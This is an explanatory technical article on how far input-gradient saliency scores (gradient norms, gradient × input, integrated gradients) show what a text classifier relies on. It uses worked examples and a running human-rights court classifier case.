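# How far input-gradient saliency scores can be trusted as evidence of what a text model relies on

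## What is an input-gradient saliency score, and what is it taken to show?

An input-gradient saliency score is a number assigned to one word in a text that a machine-learning model has processed. It measures how steeply the model's output rises or falls when the numbers representing that word change by a tiny amount. Software usually displays the scores as a heat-map over the text, with the strongest colour on the highest-scoring words, and people tend to read the coloured words as the ones the model relied on. Researchers applied the technique to neural image classifiers in 2013 and to text from 2014 onwards.

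Some text classifiers take the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights and predict whether the court found a violation. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019) introduced a public dataset of such cases and reported that neural networks beat an older word-counting method on it. The paper also suggested that human-rights organisations and legal scholars could use such models to look for biases in judicial decisions. To do that, they would need to know which parts of the facts drive a prediction, and a heat-map is the quickest tool to try.

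### From a text to a slope

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table that covers the whole vocabulary. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) used 10 numbers per word and a vocabulary of 29,493 words. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used 60 numbers per word, and larger models use hundreds. The network combines the embeddings, layer by layer, into a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes and a single logit z, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−z), so a logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 4 gives 98%.

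Write f for the logit and x_i for the embedding of the i-th word. The gradient at that word is the list of partial derivatives

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

with one slope for each number in the embedding. Each slope gives the change in the logit per unit of change in that one number while everything else stays fixed, for changes so small that the curve looks straight. A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses) yields the gradients for every word at once. Training differentiates the loss, a measure of the model's error, whereas for saliency one normally differentiates the prediction itself, as *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) points out.

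*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies using the gradient to measure importance by starting with a linear model. In such a model, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the size of a pixel's weight defines how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one input a straight-line approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion) matches it closely, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. The paper interprets a large derivative as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. It also notes that Baehrens and colleagues used a similar technique in 2010. The argument holds only near that input, within a range that depends on how sharply the network curves there.

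One can compute the gradient of the probability instead of the logit. For a two-class model with one logit, this makes little difference to the ranking of words. By the chain rule, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, and this factor is the same for every word in the text. When the prediction is near-certain, the factor shrinks all the scores; at p = 0.98 it is about 0.02. With three or more classes, the ranking can change, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities for that reason when they generated images typical of a class. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give the opposing argument that only the probability carries information about one class relative to the rest.

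### From many slopes to one score

A word has one slope for each number in its embedding, but a heat-map shows one value per word, so the slopes have to be reduced to a single value. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute slope among a pixel's three colour channels. Text researchers have not settled on a single rule.

The gradient norm measures the length of the gradient, in one of two ways:

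$$\|g_i\|_1 = \sum_j |g_{ij}| \qquad\qquad \|g_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_{ij}^2}$$

Li and colleagues extended the use of gradient magnitude to words, plotting one cell for each number in each embedding. Bastings and colleagues trace the L1 norm (or the mean absolute value, which ranks words identically) to them and the L2 norm to later work. The L2 norm of the gradient is the rate at which the logit rises when the word's embedding moves in the direction that increases the logit fastest. Because a norm is never negative, it doesn't show whether a word favours the predicted class or counts against it.

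The mean gradient averages the slopes with their signs, (1/d) Σ_j g_ij for an embedding of d numbers. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) lists averaging and the L2 norm as the two most common reductions. Averaging is hard to defend geometrically, because it measures only how the output changes when every number in the embedding rises equally, and nothing makes that direction special. For example, a gradient of (c, −c) averages to zero however large c is.

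Gradient × input is the dot product

$$g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, x_{ij}.$$

Denil and colleagues derived this score from the way a word enters the network. A word can be represented as a long column of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, and multiplying the embedding table by that column gives the word's embedding. The derivative of the output with respect to that 1 is the dot product of gradient and embedding, so the score measures how the output responds when the whole embedding is scaled up or down. It is also a linear estimate of how far the logit would fall if zeros replaced the embedding. Their version differed from the one now in use. They differentiated the loss, computed against a label opposite to the network's prediction, and took the absolute value, while most later authors keep the sign.

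Integrated gradients come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who wanted to repair a defect of the plain gradient, namely that the slope can be zero where the output has levelled off, even for a feature that helped to bring it there. The method needs a reference input x′, an "empty" text to compare with. One walks from the reference input to the real input in m equal steps along a straight line, moving all the words together, computes the gradient at each step, averages, and multiplies by the distance covered:

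$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

With enough steps, the scores of all the words add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output on the real text and on the reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness and recommend using it to check the arithmetic. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference. For text, they used all-zero embeddings as the reference input. They acknowledge that this corresponds to no valid text, but defend the choice by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Other researchers use the embedding of a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word.

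The case for integrated gradients rests on axioms. One requires that if the input and the reference input differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Another requires that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical scores. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its class to treat interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supplies four new sets of axioms that do single the method out. Even a sound uniqueness proof doesn't settle which method to prefer. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference input of (0, 0) and a real input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole change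 in output to x₁, while a rival rule from the economics of cost-sharing splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. The axioms fix how to divide a total among the words, but they don't establish whether that division matches anything in the network's computation.

### A word with two numbers

Suppose a word has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient of the logit at that word is (0.5, 1). The last two rows of the table assume that the gradient is constant along the path, as it would be in a linear model.

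| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | √(0.5² + 1²) | 1.12 |
| Gradient norm (L1) | 0.5 + 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean gradient | (0.5 + 1) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference input (0, 0) | 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference input (−1, −1) | 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 0 | 1.5 |

This word would have no colour on a heat-map of gradient × input, because its contributions of +1 and −1 cancel. The zero means only that slightly stretching or shrinking the word's vector leaves the logit unchanged. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a word. With the derivation by Denil and colleagues, this estimate becomes the dot product of the gradient with the new embedding minus the old one. If the new word's embedding is (−1, −1), the difference is (−3, 0)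 and the estimated change in the logit is 0.5 × (−3) + 1 × 0 = −1.5. A word can therefore score zero even when replacing it would, as estimated from the same gradient, change the output considerably.

The effect of the swap depends on the starting logit. If the logit was 1, the swap lowers the probability from 73% to 38% and changes the label. If it was 4, the probability falls from 98% to 92% and the label stays the same.

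The −1.5 is an estimate, because the gradient describes the model's behaviour only near the original word, and the replacement word is a long way from it. Such estimates are still good enough for some purposes. Ebrahimi and colleagues used them to search for changes that make a classifier err, since one backward pass let them estimate the effect of every candidate change without running the model on each one. Against a news classifier that reads text character by character, the search succeeded on more than 90% of the texts, even when they counted only errors that the classifier made with a probability of at least 0.9. However, the search went through many candidates and used the classifier's actual output to decide which ones counted, and a heat-map usually comes with no such check.

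The table also helps explain a disagreement that practitioners meet early on. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score of any word from the L2 norm, the lowest from gradient × input and a middling one from integrated gradients, for the same model and the same prediction. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, give a similar case, where the methods highlight different words of "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" to explain why a model chose "are" as the next word. The methods can disagree without any of them having miscalculated, because they measure different things. The norm measures the steepest slope in any direction, gradient × input measures the slope along the word's own vector, and integrated gradients measures a difference from a chosen empty reference input. Bastings and colleagues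 compare 16 versions of what could in some sense be called "the gradient", counting the choices of logit or probability, reduction, reference input and number of steps.

### What people read into a highlight

Papers differ in how much they take the scores to show. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says only that gradients reflect the response of the prediction to infinitesimal changes in the input. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) treats the highest-scoring tokens as those that contribute most to the model's final decision. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the practice of treating the highest-scoring part of a sentence as its interpretable content. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for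 Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) goes further and describes explanation methods as attempts to reveal the reasons behind a prediction.

A model relies on a feature if a specified change to that feature would change its prediction. The change has to be specified because deleting a word may flip the label even when replacing it with a synonym does not. Reliance is a property of the model, while faithfulness and plausibility are properties of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper treats a heat-map as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others, which can be tested and found wrong.

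An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the colours are unrelated to how the model reached its output. In their more worrying example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows what the prediction was actually based on.

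Much of the early evidence for saliency scores concerns plausibility, or something close to it. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a public competition and reached an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, with a network trained without any boxes. This is a respectable result for finding objects, but it is little evidence of what the classifier used, because, as Sundararajan and colleagues observe, the surroundings may also contribute to a prediction, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Denil and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring fifth of the sentences in each film review and gave them to a second, simpler classifier, which scored 82.8% on these extracts, 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on sentences picked at random. The scores had clearly found passages that carry the label, but the second classifier was the one using those passages,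 so the test left open whether the first had depended on them. Atanasova and colleagues, who also compare scores with words that people marked, say that agreement does not necessarily mean the scores explain the model's predictions.

Suppose now that a classifier of human-rights cases predicts a violation and the heat-map puts its strongest colour on "detained". A reader might draw any of these conclusions:

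1. The output is locally sensitive to this word.
2. The prediction would change without it.
3. The model uses a general rule about it.
4. This is the model's reason.

The gradient norm measures local sensitivity by definition, so correct code is enough to establish that sensitivity. But hardly any of the points close to the embedding of "detained" are embeddings of words, so the norm measures sensitivity to changes that no one could make by editing the text.

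The claim that the prediction would change without the word is about reliance, and it concerns a large change to the input. "Without" could mean deleting the word, replacing it with a mask token, or replacing it with another word, such as "questioned". Gradient × input approximates only the effect of replacing the word's embedding with zeros, by extending a straight line far from the original embedding, where the gradient was measured. The approximation can err in either direction, since the output may flatten out and the model may rely on other words instead. Even a correct estimate of the fall in the logit does not show whether the label would change unless the logit's original distance from zero is also known.

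Scores on one text can suggest a general rule that the model follows, but such a rule also covers texts that the reader has not looked at. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to tell what type of answer a question calls for, and the scores on a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley suggested that "charles" had become a trigger for yes-or-no answers. This is a valuable lead for a developer, who could test the rule by trying other questions with "charles" in them, and the same question with another name. The classifier of human-rights cases might depend on "detained" in one account but not in the next, where the police released the applicant within the hour. It might also follow a general rule about detention without needing the word in a particular case, because the account also mentions a cell and a prison doctor.

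The strongest claim is that a high-scoring word is the model's reason for its output, and an example from Li and colleagues shows how this can fail. They gave the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" to a simple recurrent network, which reads word by word. The scores were high on the second clause and near zero on "I hate the movie". Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and when they fed it the second clause alone, it labelled that clause positive with confidence. It must therefore have drawn on the first clause, despite the low scores there. Li and colleagues conclude that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for strongly non-linear cases. The classification depended on how the two clauses combined, which a list with one number per word cannot record. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method also leaves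 the interactions between features and the logic of the network unaddressed.

Jacovi and Goldberg find no agreed definition of a model's reasoning process, or of what would make two such processes the same. They also note that heat-maps depend on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They expect no method to be perfectly faithful and propose judging faithfulness by degree, asking whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. The word "reason" is even riskier with court cases, because it can also mean a justification that a judge could cite. That the state detained someone without review is a reason, in this sense, for finding a violation. A lawyer who sees "detained" highlighted will supply that argument unprompted, and would do so just as readily if the classifier had only picked up a habit in how the court's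 registry writes up cases that end in a violation.

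## When does the gradient differ from what the model relies on?

Inferring reliance from a gradient requires assuming something about how the model's output changes between the original text and an edited one. This assumption fails in several ways, which are easiest to see in models small enough to work out by hand. In the examples below, a single number x represents each word, and setting x to 0 stands for replacing the word's embedding with zeros.

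### Saturation

Suppose a classifier outputs the probability p = σ(8x), where x is the input value for one word and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts a logit into a probability. At x = 1, p is 0.9997 and its slope is 8p(1 − p), or about 0.003. Gradient × input therefore predicts that setting x to 0 will lower the probability by about 0.003. The probability actually falls to 0.5, a drop more than 180 times as large.

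The flattening in this example comes entirely from converting the logit into a probability. The logit is 8x, so its slope is 8 everywhere, and gradient × input gives 8, the amount by which the logit falls when x goes from 1 to 0. Using the logit instead of the probability takes no extra computation. In a two-class model, this doesn't change how words rank within a text, but it does change comparisons between texts. Probability scores are logit scores multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 700 times as large at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.9997. Scores based on probabilities can therefore suggest that the model barely used the words in the texts it classifies most confidently.

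Saturation inside the network does more harm, because it can affect one word and spare another. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a unit that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on, which makes it the same as min(1, x) for any positive x. Now put such a unit beside an ordinary word, in a model with the logit

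$$f = 4\min(1, x_1) + x_2, \qquad x_1 = 2,\; x_2 = 1.$$

The logit is 5, which gives a probability of 99.3%. The gradient of the logit is (0, 1), and so is gradient × input, so a heat-map of either would colour only the second word. Yet zeroing the second word lowers the probability only to 98%, while zeroing the first lowers it to 73%. Differentiating the probability instead wouldn't help, because the logit's gradient for the first word is already zero.

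Gradient × input can also overstate an input's effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs 0 until x passes 10 and then outputs x − 10. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the score is 10.1, about a hundred times the effect of setting x to 0. Just below x = 10, the score is 0. A tiny change in the input can therefore take a word from no highlighting to full highlighting.

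Integrated gradients correct both faults because they also use the slopes between the reference input and the text. For the two-word logit above, with zeros as the reference input, they give (4, 1), which are the true effects of zeroing each word. Each step between the reference input and the text requires one gradient computation. For σ(8x), twenty steps give a score of 0.450 instead of 0.4997, an error of 10%, because the curve rises mostly near x = 0, where widely spaced steps follow it poorly. A hundred steps reduce the error to 2%. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system they describe as highly non-linear.

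Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, a repair that needs less computation. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, then propagates ratios of those differences backwards, instead of slopes, in a single pass. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the scores then depend on implementation details that have no effect on the output. They built two small networks that agree on every input and showed that DeepLIFT scores them differently. The chain rule prevents this for true gradients, but it does not hold for ratios of finite differences.

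### Either word or both words

Saturation also arises when two words are redundant. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂), where either input alone is enough for the full output. "Detained" and "custody" might be redundant in this way in the facts of one case. In a model that computes x₁·x₂, by contrast, neither word has any effect without the other, as might happen with "detained" and "unlawfully". The table adds a model in which the words contribute independently. All three models output 1 when both words are present and 0 when both are missing.

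| Model, at (1, 1) | Gradient | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Fall without word 1 | Fall without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Both are needed: x₁·x₂ | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Independent: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients averages each word's slope as both words move together from 0 to 1, through the points (t, t). In the either-word model, the output rises until t = 0.5 and then stays level, so each word's slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages 0.5. In the both-words model, the slope for word 1 equals the current value of word 2, which also averages 0.5. The scores are therefore the same in both models, although deleting "detained" would leave the either-word model's output unchanged and reduce the both-words model's output to 0.

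In these three cases, the plain gradient exactly matches the effect of removing one word, though this is not guaranteed in general. But it does not show that the either-word model depends on the pair, and in the both-words model its scores add up to twice the output.

Shrikumar and colleagues count the either-word network as a failure for removal tests too, since removing one input at a time makes both look unimportant. Whether it is a failure depends on what reliance means. If it means that a stated change would alter the prediction, this model relies on having at least one of "detained" and "custody", but not on either word alone. The 0.5 from integrated gradients is a word's share of the credit for their joint effect, and deleting one word does not change the output by that amount. This kind of redundancy is probably common in accounts of a case, which tend to mention the central facts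 several times in different words.

Changing the words jointly does distinguish the models. The output with both words, minus the output with only word 1, minus the output with only word 2, plus the output with neither, is −1 when either word is enough, +1 when both are needed and 0 when they contribute independently. This takes four runs of the model per pair. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, not counting groups of three, so in practice a researcher has to suspect a pair before testing it.

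### A correct total can hide a wrong division

Completeness, the property that integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), follows from the chain rule. Let t run from 0 to 1 and write x(t) = x′ + t(x − x′) for the point reached on the straight line. The output changes along the line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x(t)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x(t)).$$

Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change in output on the left and a sum of integrated gradients, one per word, on the right.

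Completeness gives integrated gradients an advantage over a gradient norm, whose size means little on its own. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), completeness lets us read each score as a part of the change in output, because the scores add up to the whole change. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn likewise write that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. If the output is a logit, a score of 0.5 then means a contribution of half a point to a known total change.

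The derivation works for any smooth path from the reference input to the text, not only a straight line. Every path gives the same total, but the choice of path determines how that total is divided among the words. In the x₁·x₂ example, switching on word 1 before word 2 gives scores of (0, 1), because the output stays at 0 until word 2 comes in. The reverse order gives (1, 0), and the straight line gives (0.5, 0.5). All three satisfy completeness, since each pair sums to the change in output. Wang and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a system with as many unknowns as there are features and only one prediction to fix them. For a text of 1,000 words, completeness fixes the sum of the scores, so 999 of them can still take any value.

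Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice of method by requiring equal scores for interchangeable words. In the table above, that requirement makes the three models harder to distinguish. The two words are interchangeable and the total is 1, so every method that is both complete and symmetric must return (0.5, 0.5) for all three models. This includes the rival cost-sharing rule that averages over every order of switching the words on. No method of this kind can distinguish "either" from "both".

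Integrated gradients can also divide credit between words badly even when the scores satisfy completeness, meaning they sum to the change in the model's output. Adding the term 0.001·sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to any model never shifts its output by more than 0.001, so no edit to the text would reveal it. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the values for the two words are always equal and the term is always zero, but its slopes are +10 for word 1 and −10 for word 2. Integrated gradients therefore add 10 to the first word's score and subtract 10 from the second's, which leaves the sum unchanged. This example adapts one from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020), which adds a small, rapid ripple to a model's loss to show that its gradients can change drastically while the loss barely changes. Training is unlikely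 to produce exactly this function, but completeness does not rule it out, and other researchers have proved an impossibility theorem for scores that are complete and linear.

Measurements on real models also suggest that a more accurate total need not bring better scores. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) applied integrated gradients to a BERT model (a widely used pretrained network) that classifies sentences from film reviews. Increasing the steps from 50 to 250 reduced the error in the total from 0.304 to 0.055. The paper also measured comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted class's probability falls when the highest-scoring words are removed. This rose only from 0.345 to 0.352.

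### The same function added to every logit

So far the function has been fixed and the question has been how to summarise it. With two or more logits there is also a choice of which function to differentiate. A classifier with several classes usually turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Srinivas and Fleuret observed what follows if one adds the same function g(x) to every logit:

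$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g.$$

Every probability stays the same on every text, while the gradient of each logit changes by whatever one likes.

Suppose a classifier has the logits 3x₁ + x₂ for "violation" and x₁ + x₂ for "no violation", where x₁ stands for "detained" and x₂ for "applicant". With both words present, the logits are 4 and 2, and the probability of a violation is 88%. Only the difference between the logits, 2x₁, affects that probability, so "applicant" plays no part in the prediction. Adding g = 5x₂ − 3x₁ to both logits changes the violation logit to 6x₂ and its gradient from (3, 1) to (0, 6), so the heat-map highlights only "applicant". The difference between the logits is still 2x₁, so the probability is still 88%.

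The fault affects every score taken from a single logit, including the gradient norm, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Checking completeness doesn't reveal it, because the integrated gradients of the altered logit still add up to its new value of 6. A two-class model with only one logit doesn't have this fault, because that logit already acts as a difference between the classes, so adding anything to it changes the probability.

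*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied the manipulation to a large image classifier. Heat-maps from the altered network's logits marked the upper left corner of the picture, whatever class the network assigned, while heat-maps from its probabilities did not change. This tampering was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could also produce models with the same outputs and very different logit gradients. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favor one g over another.

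There are two remedies, and the algebra is short. The gradient of a probability is

$$\nabla p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j\Big).$$

Adding ∇g to every logit gradient leaves the bracket unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the ∇g terms cancel. ∇g also cancels in the gradient of a difference between two logits, ∇(f_i − f_j). In the example, this gradient is correctly (2, 0) both before and after the change.

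Using probabilities brings back the saturation of the first example, with scores close to zero whenever the model is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn of a related problem with the gradient of the loss, which is so small when the model is confident that noise left over from training can swamp it. Logit differences avoid this, but with more than two classes someone has to choose the rival class, and each choice can produce a different heat-map. For example, the words that favour a violation of the ban on torture over a violation of the right to liberty may differ from those that favour it over no violation.

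Logit gradients often look sensible, which is puzzling if g is arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit partly reflects how typical an input is of its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the input more typical. They trained image classifiers with a penalty that strengthens this property, which lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. The penalised networks' gradients were better than the original network's own gradients at identifying pixels that the original network did not need. That fits their suggestion, although the evidence comes from images and from a removal test. In a court classifier, a stock phrase could get a high score because it is typical of cases that end in a violation, even if it is just as typical of other cases. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients altogether.

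### Points that are not words

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input. In an image, this could be a slightly darker pixel, but a tiny change to a word's embedding doesn't produce another word. Integrated gradients average the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as zero, to the word's embedding. If the embedding is (2, −1), the halfway point is (1, −0.5), which may not be near any word. The network was never trained on such vectors, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles language, yet they count as much as any others in the average.

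Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to make the path pass near real words. Starting from the word in the text, their algorithm picks the next stop from the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts that stop so that each number in its embedding lies between the corresponding numbers for the original word and the reference input. They require this so that the sum approximates the integral properly. Suppose the word is (2, −1), the reference input is (0, 0) and the chosen neighbour is (1, 0.5). The 1 can stay, but 0.5 does not lie between −1 and 0, so with 30 steps the algorithm replaces it with −0.97. The resulting stop, (1, −0.97), is not the neighbour's embedding and probably not any other word's.

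The detour therefore reduces the problem without removing it. On one set of film-review sentences, the better of their two variants cut the average distance to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.227 for one model and from 0.669 to 0.439 for another. The method beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, on tests that mostly involved removing words. Human raters also preferred its highlights, which is evidence of plausibility. But closeness to real words explained little of the gain. Its correlation with one of the removal measures averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 across the nine combinations. Sanyal and Ren add that nothing in the method ensures the intermediate sentences are meaningful.

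The detour also weakens the completeness check. Adding steps makes the total more accurate on a straight path, but here it lengthens the path and increases the error. Sanyal and Ren reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% by inserting midpoints between the stops, but their results on the removal measure were slightly worse. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, later found much larger median errors for the same method, between 30% and 110%. Their own version spaces the stops evenly along the straight line and then looks for a word near each. It lowers the median error to between 15% and 31% but takes more computing time. These errors are still several times the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues treat as acceptable.

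It's doubtful that discreteness was the main problem. Sanyal and Ren used the padding token, a filler that brings short texts up to a standard length, as the reference input. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token, ordinary integrated gradients beat their discretised version on 26 of 27 removal measurements. The newer version by Sinha Roy and Kundu is also in doubt. Their method starts from mask tokens, but on one dataset their figures for ordinary integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. The improvement they report may therefore come from the reference input and owe little to the path. For the same model and dataset, Enguehard reports a comprehensiveness of 0.445 for the ordinary method with mask tokens, compared with Sinha Roy and Kundu's 0.389.

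Enguehard locates the trouble elsewhere. Because integrated gradients move all the words together, the points in between are sentences in which every word is partly erased, and their meaning may have nothing to do with the original. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the text intact. By completeness, a word's total is then

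$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked}).$$

The repaired score equals the effect of masking the word, which one can measure by masking it and running the model once more, without gradients. It is therefore a one-word removal test and shares the weakness of such tests. If either of two words is enough to produce the model's output, both score zero. The scores also no longer add up to the change from a fully masked text, and the running time grows with the number of words. Enguehard needed about five days to score 2,000 film reviews with BERT on a single graphics processor. Plain masking would avoid most of that time.

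### What counts as an empty text

The gradient norm needs no reference input. Gradient × input implicitly uses an all-zero reference, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. With integrated gradients, the user chooses the reference, and the meaning of a score depends on that choice.

Zeros are a natural choice only if zero means something in the embedding table. Models such as BERT add a vector for each word's position to its embedding before the first layer. Subtracting (1, 1) from every word's embedding and adding (1, 1) to every position vector would therefore leave the network's output unchanged on every text. But a word with the embedding (2, −1) would now have (1, −2), and with a gradient of (0.5, 1) its gradient × input would go from 0 to −1.5. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrated this effect on handwritten digits by comparing two networks that differed only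 in whether pixel values ran from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero changed between the two, while plain gradients and integrated gradients from a black image did not. Integrated gradients from a mask token would also stay the same in the text model, because the mask token's embedding shifts along with all the others.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the integrated-gradients scores add up to roughly the output itself. Sinha Roy and Kundu checked this for one model and got an output of 0.07 for a text of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for a text of 100 padding tokens. Scores computed against the padding text therefore leave out the 1.12 that the model outputs without any real words. Suppose a court classifier gives a fully masked text an 80% probability of a violation, because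 most of its training cases ended in one. If a real case also gets 80%, its integrated gradients relative to the masked text add up to zero. Individual scores may still be large and cancel out, but the facts of the case had no net effect on the prediction, and a heat-map showing only the positive scores would wrongly suggest that they raised the probability.

An output near zero also doesn't guarantee that an input is empty. Sundararajan and colleagues want a reference input that carries no signal, and they point out that an imperceptible change to a picture can bring the network's score for some class to zero. Artefacts of that change would then show up in the attributions. For text, it is hard to say which input carries no signal. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the integrated gradients of a question-answering model. It suggests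 that the all-zero reference input may be the cause and calls the choice of reference an open issue. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidates for one model: zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average embedding of the vocabulary. In all four, it keeps the special markers at the start and end of the text, so those markers score zero and the total attribution goes to the words.

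The argument for mask tokens is that the model has learned to treat them as missing words. Enguehard notes that padding receives no such training and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same case for a model trained with masks, and adds that models which write text one word after another have no trained equivalent, so zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs for them. Sinha Roy and Kundu consider zeros or padding a suitable substitute in such models, but they tested only models that have a mask token. Even training with masks only replaces whole words. It doesn't include vectors 40% of the way from a mask to "detained", and it may never include a text made up entirely of masks.

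Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference input by asking what one wants to measure differences against. If a lawyer compares the facts of a case with a fully masked text, the scores measure the effect of having this account rather than none. If the lawyer compares them with the same account but with "questioned" in place of "detained", the scores measure the effect of detention rather than questioning, and all the other words score zero because they don't change. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues averaged over several reference inputs made by shuffling the original sequence. Shuffling a text this way would keep its vocabulary but destroy its word order, so the scores would mainly reflect word order.

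Averaging over ten reference inputs takes ten times as much computation as using one, and it can hide disagreement between them. A word that scores +2 against one reference and −2 against another averages to zero, the same as a word that has no effect. Bastings and colleagues tested which versions of the scores find a cue known to decide the label, and found that such choices can matter a good deal.

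## Do the scores depend on what the model has learned?

A heat-map can look sensible without containing any information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter needs no trained network, yet its output looks strikingly like the maps that some saliency methods produce for an image classifier. A text equivalent would be a program that colours the rarest words in an account of a case. It would mark "detained" and "handcuffed" and leave "the" blank, whichever classifier it was used with, and a lawyer might well find the result convincing.

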